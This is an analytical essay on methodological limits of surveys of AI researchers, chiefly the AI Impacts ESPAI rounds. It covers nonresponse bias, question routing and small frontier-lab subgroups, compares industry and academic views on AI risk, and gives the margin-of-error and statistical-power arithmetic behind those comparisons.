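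A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, argued that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias, and pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for surveys with rates above 60%. Such a threshold is a reasonable precaution, since a high response rate limits how much nonrespondents can bias the results. But no large survey of AI researchers comes close to it, so applying it would mean discarding all of them without finding out which answers were wrong.

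The survey's average forecast for frontier-lab staff will be biased if, within the labs, the likelihood of responding is correlated with the forecast. Suppose half of the lab staff on the list expect a milestone in five years and half in 15, for a true average of ten. If both halves respond at 10%, the survey gets few answers but the right average. If the first half responds at 12% and the second at 8%, the average among those who answer is nine years. Comparing response rates in industry and academia would not reveal this one-year error, because the labs' overall response rate is 10% in both cases.

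### Why people in companies may answer less often

Grace and colleagues don't test why people in industry responded less often. Several explanations are plausible, and they have different consequences for the results.

Workload is the simplest explanation for why people at companies might respond less often. They may have less time for unsolicited email, or may see less point in helping with someone else's research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the 2023 invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that more junior people would be more likely to respond because they get less email. The lower response among highly cited authors fits her guess.

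Pay could also affect who responds. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so a $50 reward works out to about $190 an hour, which is a lot for most doctoral students. A hypothetical lab researcher earning $600,000 a year makes around $300 an hour and would probably care little about an extra $50.

AI Impacts tested payment, though not separately for people in industry. It offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group had a "substantially higher" response rate, though Grace and colleagues don't give the rate for either group, and AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. Splitting the test by employer might not have shown much about industry staff, because each group had only about 1,000 people. If 200 of those worked in industry, a 10% response rate would give 20 industry responses per group.

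Larger payments might not raise the response rate. Grace wrote in the forum discussion that AI Impacts had tried paying $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". A commenter doubted this and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. AI Impacts still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to measure nonresponse bias. It would be reassuring if people who answered only for the larger payment gave the same answers as everyone else, particularly if some of them worked at the labs.

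Confidentiality rules would be a more worrying explanation. A lab might tell its staff not to answer outside surveys about future AI, or staff might worry that a forecast would hint at unreleased results. AI Impacts promised to anonymize the results, but that might not reassure a cautious employee or a company lawyer. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy could make researchers harder to hear from. No survey seems to have measured how often such rules stop people from taking part.

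If lab staff answer less often because they are busy, those who respond may still be fairly typical of their invited colleagues. If confidentiality is the obstacle, those who know the most about unreleased models are the least likely to respond, and that knowledge could well affect their forecasts. If the divide between labs and academia that Field and colleagues found comes from what lab staff see at work, a survey that loses the best-informed staff would understate it.

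A simple test would compare which questions lab staff and academics skip once they have started the survey. If confidentiality is a common worry, lab staff should skip questions about AI capabilities more often than academics do, but answer questions about society at similar rates. In 2023, people most often skipped the question about automating the job of AI researcher, which is consistent with this. But Grace and colleagues don't report skipping by employer, and the question is also hard to answer.

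### Whether skeptics stayed away

Most public debate has been about whether people skeptical of extreme AI risks declined to take part, which would make the respondents a more worried group. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he had declined the 2023 invitation after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to those that required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had similar objections but answered anyway and later regretted it.

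Dietterich's refusal is a clear case of selection by opinion. If many others refused for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are. But Van Erven took part despite disliking the questions, and two anecdotes aren't enough to tell which reaction is more common.

AI Impacts points out that most people couldn't have refused for Dietterich's reason, because they hadn't seen the questions. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This is a good argument about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. But the invitation also linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organizers and their affiliations, so recipients who were curious or already knew of ESPAI could work out what it would cover.

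The argument is probably weaker for frontier-lab staff than for most others. In its FAQ, AI Impacts presumes that people in industry are more likely than academics to recognize the organizers, and staff at labs where existential risk is a regular topic may be more likely still. AI Impacts responds that the median estimate of existential risk was at least 5% in industry too. But that median includes only industry respondents, so it can't show whether their more skeptical colleagues recognized the organizers and deleted the email.

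In 2022, AI Impacts also tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its warnings about AI. Each version got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too. Even a careful experiment would have measured only how many people responded. If a logo attracted 50 worried researchers and put off 50 skeptical ones, the response rate would stay the same but the survey would show more concern about AI.

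AI Impacts also replies that few people quit the survey once they had started. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the second question about extinction, the medians would still have been 5%. This reply is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

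This worst case leaves out the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see up to three pages of questions before having to answer any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If all 492 had answered with a lower figure, that share would have fallen to about 49% and the median to just below 5%. They are very unlikely to have all left for this reason, but a few people like Dietterich could be among them.

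AI Impacts also argues that if many skeptics were avoiding the survey, more respondents would have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. This is some evidence, but people who have spent ten minutes on a survey that pays $50 have a reason to continue even if a question annoys them. Dropout figures also exclude lab staff who never opened the survey, whether because of a company rule or because they had too much email.

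AI Impacts' strongest reply concerns respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a view on the subject, yet their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So the headline figure doesn't depend on many AI safety enthusiasts taking part. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal".

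Respondents who had thought more about the subject were more worried, although the paper's figures for the size of the difference are hard to reconcile. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". But 71% of the same group reportedly put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Since interested respondents tended to give higher estimates, overrepresenting them would probably raise the average more than the median.

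The comparison also can't rule out that skeptics are missing from both groups. Someone who has thought little about superhuman machines because the idea seems silly might ignore a survey about the future of AI, while someone equally uninformed but mildly uneasy might answer it.

The 5% median among respondents who have thought little about AI's effects is even less informative about the labs. Several labs say they are trying to build general human-level AI, so their researchers have probably thought about its effects more than most conference authors have. If so, that group excludes many lab staff.

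A forum commenter estimated that worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as others for a true share of about 20% to appear as 40% in the results. The commenter found this implausible because the largest demographic differences in response rates, such as that between academia and industry, were about 1.5 to one. That seems a sensible guess for the list as a whole, though it assumes that opinion affects response about as much as job or seniority does, which nobody has measured.

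In 2024, AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were not taking part in its survey. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions. Among other things, these two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Based on two out of 12, the share of non-responders with such reasons could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and that range doesn't account for how unusual it is to click a link to explain a refusal.

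## How question routing and broad labels shrink the subgroup

The 2023 ESPAI had more questions than one person could answer in 15 minutes, so AI Impacts used *question routing*, in which the survey software randomly gave each respondent only some of the questions. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Most individual results therefore come from at most half of the survey's 2,778 respondents, and a subgroup as small as frontier-lab staff can be left with very few answers.

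### Who saw which question

The software sent most respondents to the question about HLMI and the rest to one about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. After removing unusable answers, Grace and colleagues analyzed 1,714 forecasts of HLMI and 774 of full automation.

Each forecast also came in one of two framings. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing (fixed probabilities), and half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). The first framing produced 875 usable answers and the second 837. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

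That difference does little harm in a large sample, because random assignment splits the sample almost evenly, but it can distort the results of a small one. If 22 lab researchers got the HLMI question, chance would split them 15 to 7 or more unevenly about 13% of the time. If the 15 got the fixed-probabilities version, the group's average date would be roughly three years earlier than with an even split, even if lab researchers thought like everyone else.

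The survey also covered 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine learning paper. Each person got four of them, which left about 250 estimates per task, or about 125 in each framing.

The extinction question had three versions. In one, 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another 661 gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and 655 gave the probability that AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years.

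Everyone received a few of the questions, including whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity in the long run, which 2,704 people answered. But only 299 people assessed the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. That question, among those with the fewest answers, is the ESPAI question closest to the one on which Field and colleagues found frontier-lab staff and academics divided.

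AI Impacts argues correctly that routing doesn't bias the results, because the people who get a question are a random sample of all respondents. This holds for lab staff too. The survey team also assigned the more important questions to more people. For describing conference authors as a whole, getting only 250 answers per task is a reasonable tradeoff for covering 39 tasks. It is a much worse tradeoff for studying a twentieth of the sample, which would average about 12 answers per task.

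The subgroup shrinks further when an analysis needs answers to two routed questions from the same person. About 62% of respondents gave a usable HLMI forecast, and about 11% assessed the argument about faster progress. AI Impacts randomized these stages independently, so only about 7% of respondents, or 184 people, did both. If 90 of the respondents worked at frontier labs, about six of them would have done both.

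Pooling answers from similar questions can recover some of the lost sample. The three extinction questions together have 2,637 answers, and AI Impacts reasons that anyone who sees at least a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years must also see at least a 5% chance of it ever happening. The pooled answers can support "at least 5%" claims but not exact averages, because the question about losing control had a median answer of 10% and the others had medians of 5%.

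### From the author list to a single answer

The table below illustrates how the number of frontier-lab staff could shrink between the list of working addresses and individual questions. The shares of 2%, 5% and 10% are assumptions, and frontier-lab staff are assumed to respond at the rate estimated for industry as a whole, just under 10%.

| | Everyone | Labs are 2% of the list | Labs are 5% | Labs are 10% |
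|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 369 | 923 | 1,846 |
| Took the survey | 2,778 | 36 | 90 | 180 |
| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2,704 | 35 | 88 | 175 |
| Date of HLMI, both framings | 1,714 | 22 | 56 | 111 |
| Date of HLMI, one framing | About 856 | 11 | 28 | 55 |
| Extinction within 100 years | 655 | 8 | 21 | 42 |
| Argument about faster progress | 299 | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| Any one task | About 250 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

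The lowest and highest shares are the ends of the range that the authorship counts suggested. The 5% share is a reasonable middle value, though no count supports that figure specifically. The estimates also scale with the response rate, so if lab staff responded half as often as other people in industry, every number in the last three columns below the first row would halve.

Claims about a single company would rest on even fewer answers. If OpenAI or Anthropic made up 0.5% of the list (an invented figure), it would have 92 working addresses and about nine respondents. Two of them would have answered the question about extinction within 100 years, and a typical task would have one answer or none.

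Earlier rounds provide even less data. Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022. If lab staff made up the same share of respondents as in the 5% column, they gave about five of those answers.

Routing has already shrunk some of the subgroups that Grace and colleagues published. They compared HLMI forecasts across four groups of researchers, divided by citation count, with 53 to 63 people in each. The total, 229, is almost exactly what routing would leave of the 369 respondents whose details the team had looked up by hand, so the citation counts probably came from that sample. Labelling frontier-lab staff in the same sample would identify about 12 people under the 5% assumption, with seven HLMI forecasts between them.

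### How a survey records where people work

The funnel requires knowing which respondents work at a frontier lab. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) doesn't collect enough information to tell. Its last page of questions includes "Where do you work?", with the options industry, academia and other, but no follow-up about the employer. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' page for the next round, describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. Grace and colleagues also break down the 2023 results only by industry and academia, so that round probably recorded no more detail about employers.

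Self-reported affiliations are current, but people with joint appointments don't fit the options. If a professor who also works at a frontier lab picks academia, the labs lose one of perhaps 21 answers, while the academic average hardly changes because it includes many hundreds of people. Interns' answers depend on when the survey runs. The 2022 survey ran from June to August, when many doctoral students are working at companies, while the 2023 survey ran in October, when most are back at their universities. The same student could therefore truthfully answer "industry" in 2022 and "academia" in 2023.

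Affiliations on papers give an employer for everyone on the list, including people who never respond. But they are often out of date, and an intern's paper may carry the company's name.

Email domains are quick to check but are an imperfect guide to where someone works. A company address is decent evidence that someone worked there at some point, but it doesn't distinguish a researcher who trains large models from a colleague in another division. Researchers can keep using a university address after moving to a lab, and a personal address doesn't identify an employer.

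Looking people up by hand is probably the most accurate method, since a coder can compare a personal web page, a professional profile and recent papers. Grace and colleagues did this for the 958 people in their response check. At an assumed three minutes each, coding all 2,778 respondents would take about 140 hours, and the whole list would take more than 900. Lab staff who keep no public profile would still be hard to code.

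These methods can put the same person in different categories. The response check used hand coding, but the published comparison of opinions in industry and academia probably used respondents' own answers, as did the breakdowns by region and by prior thought in the same table. "Industry" may therefore cover slightly different people in different parts of the paper.

### Why employer names stay private

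Grace and colleagues have put anonymized answers on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research data. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that anyone can use to run new analyses, such as combining forecasts in different ways. But if the data label employers only as "industry", no analysis can separate OpenAI staff from a carmaker's staff.

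AI Impacts has a good reason not to publish respondents' employers. It promised them anonymity, and an employer's name combined with a few other facts can identify someone. The 2022 questionnaire also asks for research areas and the region of undergraduate study. If a public file listed nine people at one lab, and only one had studied in South America, her colleagues could probably work out which forecasts were hers.

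The acknowledgments make this easier. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues thank hundreds of participants who agreed to be named. Anyone could look up where these people worked and match them to a small group in the data. Counting the frontier-lab staff on the list would also give a minimum for how many took part, without linking anyone to an answer. The true number could be higher, because lab staff may be less willing than academics to be named.

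AI Impacts checked whether the details it had looked up were correlated with respondents' beliefs about HLMI, so it must have been able to match those details to answers. Unlike outsiders, it could label frontier-lab staff privately and publish only totals for all the labs together, if its promises to respondents and its ethics approval allow this. The 2022 form did say that personal data might be used in related follow-up projects.

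Routing limits even this option. Suppose AI Impacts published only results based on at least ten lab staff. Under the 5% assumption, it could report their views on HLMI and extinction but not on a typical task, for which it would have about eight answers.

### How a broad label dilutes a difference

Without a frontier-lab label, readers can only compare industry staff with academics. The difference between them averages two others, that between frontier-lab staff and academics and that between other industry staff and academics, weighted by each group's share of industry respondents. Frontier-lab staff may be a small share, in which case their answers have little effect on the average.

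Let *f* be the share of industry respondents who work at frontier labs. Let *L* be the average answer among lab staff, *O* the average among other people in industry, and *A* the average among academics. The industry average is *f* × *L* + (1 − *f*) × *O*. Subtracting *A* from both parts gives

**industry gap = *f* × (*L* − *A*) + (1 − *f*) × (*O* − *A*)**

Suppose that frontier-lab staff are a fifth of industry respondents, and that 60% of them agree with some statement, compared with 40% of academics and 40% of other industry respondents. Frontier-lab staff then differ from academics by 20 percentage points, but industry respondents as a whole differ from academics by only 4 points (0.2 × 20).

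Other companies' staff could also differ from academics, in either direction. In the next table, the labs' gap stays at 20 points and the other companies' gap varies.

| Lab staff as a share of industry respondents | Others 5 points below academics | Others equal to academics | Others 5 points above academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 40% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

These shares roughly match what the funnel implies. If 25% of non-responders worked in industry, there would be 424 industry respondents, and 36, 90 or 180 lab staff would be 8%, 21% or 42% of them.

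In the middle row, a 20-point difference at the labs can disappear because other companies differ slightly in the opposite direction. Field and colleagues' few interviews with people elsewhere in industry faintly suggest this pattern.

Estimating the labs' gap from a published industry gap is harder still, because the calculation divides by *f*. Suppose a survey finds industry staff 4 points above academics, lab staff are a fifth of industry respondents (*f* = 0.2), and other companies' staff are somewhere between 5 points below academics and 5 points above. Lab staff could then be anywhere from 0 to 40 points above academics. A larger survey would measure the 4 points more precisely but would barely narrow that range unless it also separated the labs from other companies.

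The formula applies to averages and percentages. It also applies to ESPAI's combined forecast of the probability of HLMI by any given year, because Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. It doesn't apply to medians, which may not change at all when a minority answers differently. For example, a sample of 100 industry respondents might include 20 lab staff who all put the chance of extinction at 30%, and 80 others, of whom 30 put it below 5%, 30 at exactly 5%, and 20 higher. The median would be 5% with or without the lab staff.

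## What the published comparisons of industry and academia found

Author-list surveys ask dozens of questions, but few of the published results separate industry from academia. In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues compare the two groups on two subjects: how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They break down the most quoted result, the forecast date of HLMI, by region, time in the field and citation count, but not by type of employer.

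For the question about good and bad outcomes, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The paper gives the median for each effect.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median in industry | Median in academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
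| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each entry is the median of a separate set of answers. The industry medians are slightly higher for the two good outcomes, by 2.75 and 5 percentage points, and the other three medians match. Grace and colleagues don't report the number of respondents in each sector, a margin of error or a test of the differences, so readers can't tell whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

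The median probability given for extinction was 5% in both sectors. Group sizes and margins of error are again missing, and it is unclear which answers the figure covers. The version of the question about losing control of AI had a higher median overall, so the sector medians probably come from one of the other two versions or from a combination of versions.

Grace and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about HLMI dates. They compared the details they had looked up, including sector, with respondents' beliefs about HLMI. Most of these details showed no statistically significant association, and sector isn't among the exceptions they name. But if the test used only the respondents from the response check, it probably had about 230 HLMI forecasts, with perhaps 35 from industry, so it could easily have missed a gap of several years.

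### What equal medians can hide

Grace and colleagues cite the similarity between academia and industry, among other things, as "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The medians support a version of this claim, but they don't show that the two sectors have similar views. If the industry median is 5%, at least half of the industry respondents who answered put the risk at 5% or more.

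People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers. The paper reports 35 medians for the outcome question, covering seven groups of respondents, and 32 are multiples of five. When many people give exactly the same answer, groups with quite different opinions can have the same median. In 2023, about 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, about 20% put it at 5% or a little higher, and 38% put it at 10% or more. If a fifth of a group answers exactly 5%, the group's median is 5% whether 31% or 49% give a lower answer.

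The median also ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. The two groups in this table are invented.

| Answer | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 32% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 32% | none |
| 30% | none | 48% |
| **Median answer** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Mean answer** | **4.7%** | **15.7%** |

The 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI show a similar but less extreme pattern. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both rounds, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A table of medians might not show a difference of that size between industry and academia.

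Other comparisons in the same paper have this problem. Respondents from Asia and North America both had a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but their medians for extinction were 10% and 5%, respectively. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also had a higher median for extinction than those who had thought little about it, but the same median for an extremely bad outcome. All seven groups had a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, so the match between industry and academia isn't very informative.

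Bunching can also make a small difference look large. The industry median for an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, a figure hardly anyone would give as an answer. It is probably the midpoint of the two middle answers, in the sparse range between the popular answers of 10% and 15%. If so, adding a few cautious respondents could have lowered the median to 10%, the same as in academia, and adding a few optimistic ones could have raised it to 15%.

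The share of respondents above a threshold is more informative than the median, and Grace and colleagues published such shares for seniority. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. The same shares for industry and academia, along with means and group sizes, would show much more than the medians do.

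### Main worries in the UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or about 126. In a post about the same survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that this share was consistent between academia and industry, but gives no separate percentages or group sizes.

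This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because the questions measure different things. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation. The category is also fairly narrow, since the team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "advanced AI" (2.0%) separately.

The industry figure is based on few people. Only 23% of respondents worked outside universities and research organizations, some of them in government, and neither publication reports how many worked in industry. The next table assumes that people in all sectors were equally likely to answer the question. Its last two columns also assume that a fifth of the industry respondents worked at frontier labs.

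| Industry's share of respondents | Industry answers | Existential risk, at 3.4% | Frontier-lab answers | Existential risk, at 3.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 372 | 13 | 74 | 3 |
| 15% | 558 | 19 | 112 | 4 |
| 23% (the maximum) | 855 | 29 | 171 | 6 |

Because the estimate is based on 19 people out of 558, the true share among industry researchers like those who responded could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. The survey is therefore good evidence that existential risk is not the main worry of most such researchers, but it gives little support to the claim that the share is the same in industry and academia.

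O'Donovan and colleagues also asked what data AI companies should be allowed to train their models on. In academia, 47% said companies should use text or images only with the creator's explicit permission, compared with 43% in industry. They report no significant difference between the sectors, but the sectors may still differ. If 15% of all 4,260 respondents worked in industry, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to eight points.

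The sectors differed in a few ways. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%) and somewhat more likely to name jobs (9% versus 7%). About 2% of respondents at universities and research organizations named the environment, and almost nobody in firms did. The sectors gave similar answers on whether most people understand the risks and whether computer scientists are best placed to do so.

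The difference on hype is the most convincing of these. With 51 categories and the team's significance threshold of 0.05, testing every category would produce two or three sector differences by chance. The reported p-value for hype (the probability of a gap at least this large if the sectors agreed) is 0.00002, far below that threshold. The paper gives no p-value for jobs, and a rough calculation puts it near 0.05 at best. For the environment, the paper reports 0.00002 again, which looks too low and may be a copying error. Even if all 23% of respondents outside universities and research organizations worked in firms, the figure should be about 0.0001, which would still be significant.

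### Earlier surveys

The most detailed comparison of the sectors is also the oldest, a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in autumn 2019. Their supplementary tables give averages, standard errors and group sizes by workplace for 45 items. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from those standard errors.

| Item and scale | Academic average (people) | Industry average (people) | Industry minus academic |
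|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of protecting data privacy, 0 to 3 | 2.50 (125) | 2.71 (53) | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) |
| Importance of AI that is safe and aligned with human values, 0 to 3 | 2.36 (111) | 2.38 (51) | 0.02 (−0.22 to 0.26) |
| Trust in scientific associations, 0 to 3 | 2.17 (80) | 1.77 (25) | −0.40 (−0.67 to −0.13) |
| Trust in OpenAI, 0 to 3 | 1.55 (92) | 1.21 (19) | −0.34 (−0.73 to 0.05) |
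| Trust in DeepMind, 0 to 3 | 1.41 (68) | 1.39 (30) | −0.02 (−0.39 to 0.35) |
| Familiarity with AI safety research, 0 to 4 | 2.22 (217) | 2.31 (77) | 0.09 (−0.17 to 0.35) |
| Support for work on lethal autonomous weapons, −2 to 2 | −1.31 (234) | −1.29 (82) | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.27) |
| Support for work on surveillance for intelligence agencies, −2 to 2 | −0.19 (216) | −0.54 (77) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.03) |
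| How openly to share trained models, 0 to 5 | 3.54 (107) | 3.05 (42) | −0.49 (−0.95 to −0.03) |

The interval excludes zero for eight of the 45 items, though only barely for a couple of them. Chance alone would produce about two. The sectors therefore probably differed on some subjects in 2019, but it's hard to be sure which. Privacy is a plausible candidate, because industry researchers rated data privacy and the prevention of intrusive surveillance as more important than academic researchers did, and were more opposed to building surveillance tools.

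Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the sectors on how openly to share research. They also found no effect of working in industry when they combined all the governance issues, or all the organizations that respondents rated for trust. But combining items can cancel real differences. Industry researchers trusted the US military more than academics did (1.00 versus 0.54) and Amazon less (0.63 versus 0.92), and these gaps partly offset each other in an average over all organizations.

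The two groups also overlap, because the team allowed one person to count as both academic and industry when it looked up workplaces in public sources. In its check of who had responded, 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% had both labels. They count toward both averages, which makes the sectors look more alike than they would if each person had one label.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the forecasts from the same survey. The researchers used 289 forecasts to look for characteristics that predicted when people expected human-level machine intelligence. They highlight where people had studied as undergraduates and how the question was worded, and mention no difference by sector.

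The researchers answered before ChatGPT existed, and some opinions have changed since. For example, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in 2019 and 5% in ESPAI 2023, although the two surveys defined human-level AI differently. No later author-list survey seems to have repeated the trust questions by sector. The closest later evidence is the 2024 UCL survey, which also found modest sector differences on a few subjects and similar answers on others.

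*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. The main results cover the 327 respondents who had published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 22%, or about 72 people, in industry. The headline results combine the sectors. For instance, according to Grace and colleagues, 36% of all 327 agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

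The team also recruited differently from the other surveys, advertising through a mailing list, social media and flyers at a conference, and sending personal invitations to 568 senior authors. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Michael and colleagues suspect that their use of Twitter and personal networks explains part of this gap. Those methods could also have reached staff at some companies more than others.

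Pew's survey is larger, but O'Donovan and colleagues summarize only its comparison of experts with the public. Experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. This comparison treats the experts as one group, so it can't show whether those in companies agreed with those in universities.

### From industry respondents to the people building models

These comparisons describe industry researchers who had published, had received an invitation or seen an advertisement, and had chosen to answer. At least half of the industry respondents in ESPAI 2023 gave extinction a probability of 5% or more, which contradicts the view that company researchers generally dismiss the risk.

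Most of the survey's respondents worked in universities or research organizations, and the survey doesn't identify which of the rest helped to build frontier models. The finding that industry and academia gave the same answer therefore doesn't show that frontier-lab staff agree with academics. Karanam's post could give readers that impression, because it ends by describing the respondents as "the people building it", meaning AI.

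That inference fails even within the sample. Suppose ESPAI 2023 had 424 industry respondents and 90 of them worked at frontier labs, as in the earlier example. A median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome requires at least 212 of the 424 to answer 5% or more, and all 212 could be among the 334 people at other companies. The published median is therefore compatible with all 90 lab respondents answering below 5%, and also with all 90 answering above it, though neither is likely.

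The UCL figure has the same weakness, because grouping frontier-lab staff with the rest of industry can dilute their answers. If 19 of 558 industry respondents named existential risk, and 112 of the 558 worked at frontier labs, the share among lab staff could be anything from 0% (if none of the 19 were lab staff) to 17% (if all of them were). The industry share would be 3.4% either way.

Labeling the lab staff separately would fix this, but the result would still describe only those who publish and respond. Zhang and colleagues warn that their survey may underweight product-focused researchers in industry. Even the industry researchers who publish have varied jobs. In the NLP survey, Michael and colleagues asked whether people's jobs were "publication-oriented", and only 62% of the industry respondents said yes, although all of them had at least two recent papers. The other 38%, about 27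 people, are probably more like the lab engineers whom author lists miss. Comparing their opinions with those of the other 45 or so would be a small but relevant test of whether publishing is associated with different views.

Agreement between the sectors is some evidence about why lab staff might differ from academics. If working for any company that profits from AI made researchers play down its risks, the effect should appear across industry, and a survey with enough industry respondents could find it. The medians in ESPAI 2023 show at most a slight tendency of this kind, in industry's somewhat higher figures for good outcomes. But one explanation that Field and colleagues heard for the divide is that lab staff see unreleased progress first-hand, which is specific to frontier labs. Even if that access had changed the minds of nearly everyone at the labs, the views of industry as a whole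 could still match those of academics.

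## What a subgroup of a given size can show

If AI Impacts labeled the frontier-lab staff among the respondents to its 2023 survey, it would probably find between 36 and 180 people. They aren't a random sample of all technical staff at the labs, but treating them as one for now makes it possible to work out how much uncertainty comes from small numbers alone.

### Margins of error for a share

A random sample can, by luck, contain more people with some opinion than the population does. The *margin of error* describes how large that luck is likely to be. If a share *p* of a sample of *n* people agree with a statement, the usual 95% margin is

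**margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

If researchers drew many samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The margin is widest when *p* is one half.

With 20 people, the margin of error is at most about 22 percentage points. If half of them agreed with a statement, the true share among lab staff could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. This maximum falls to 14 points with 50 people, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Halving it takes four times as many people. If lab staff are 5% of the list, question routing leaves about eight of them on a typical ESPAI task, which gives a maximum margin of about 35 points.

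The formula is unreliable when few people agree. If two out of 20 do, it gives 10% plus or minus 13 points, so the interval starts below zero. If nobody agrees, it gives a margin of zero, even though some lab staff outside the sample may agree. If 10% of all lab staff held some view, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the standard formula is erratic and that the usual textbook advice on when to trust it is misleading. For small samples they recommend two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. With *z* standing for 1.96, it runs between the two values of

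**(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

For two people out of 20, the Wilson interval is 3% to 30%. It extends further above 10% than below because the true share can't be less than zero.

### How large a gap has to be

Comparing lab staff with other researchers takes more people than describing them does, since the result has to stand out from chance. A gap is *statistically significant* at the usual 5% level if its p-value is below 0.05. *Power* is the chance of getting a significant result when there is a true gap of a given size, and researchers usually plan for 80%. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true gap that reaches this power:

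**minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))**

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed to pass it 80% of the time. For shares near one half, the formula gives these results:

| People in the subgroup | Compared with 2,000 others | Compared with a group of the same size |
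|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 400 | 8 points | 10 points |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the middle column comes from the smaller group. With 20 lab staff, the minimum would still be 31 points even if there were two million others instead of 2,000. ESPAI's large sample therefore helps little when comparing a small subgroup with everyone else. The last column is for comparing two labs, where both groups are small.

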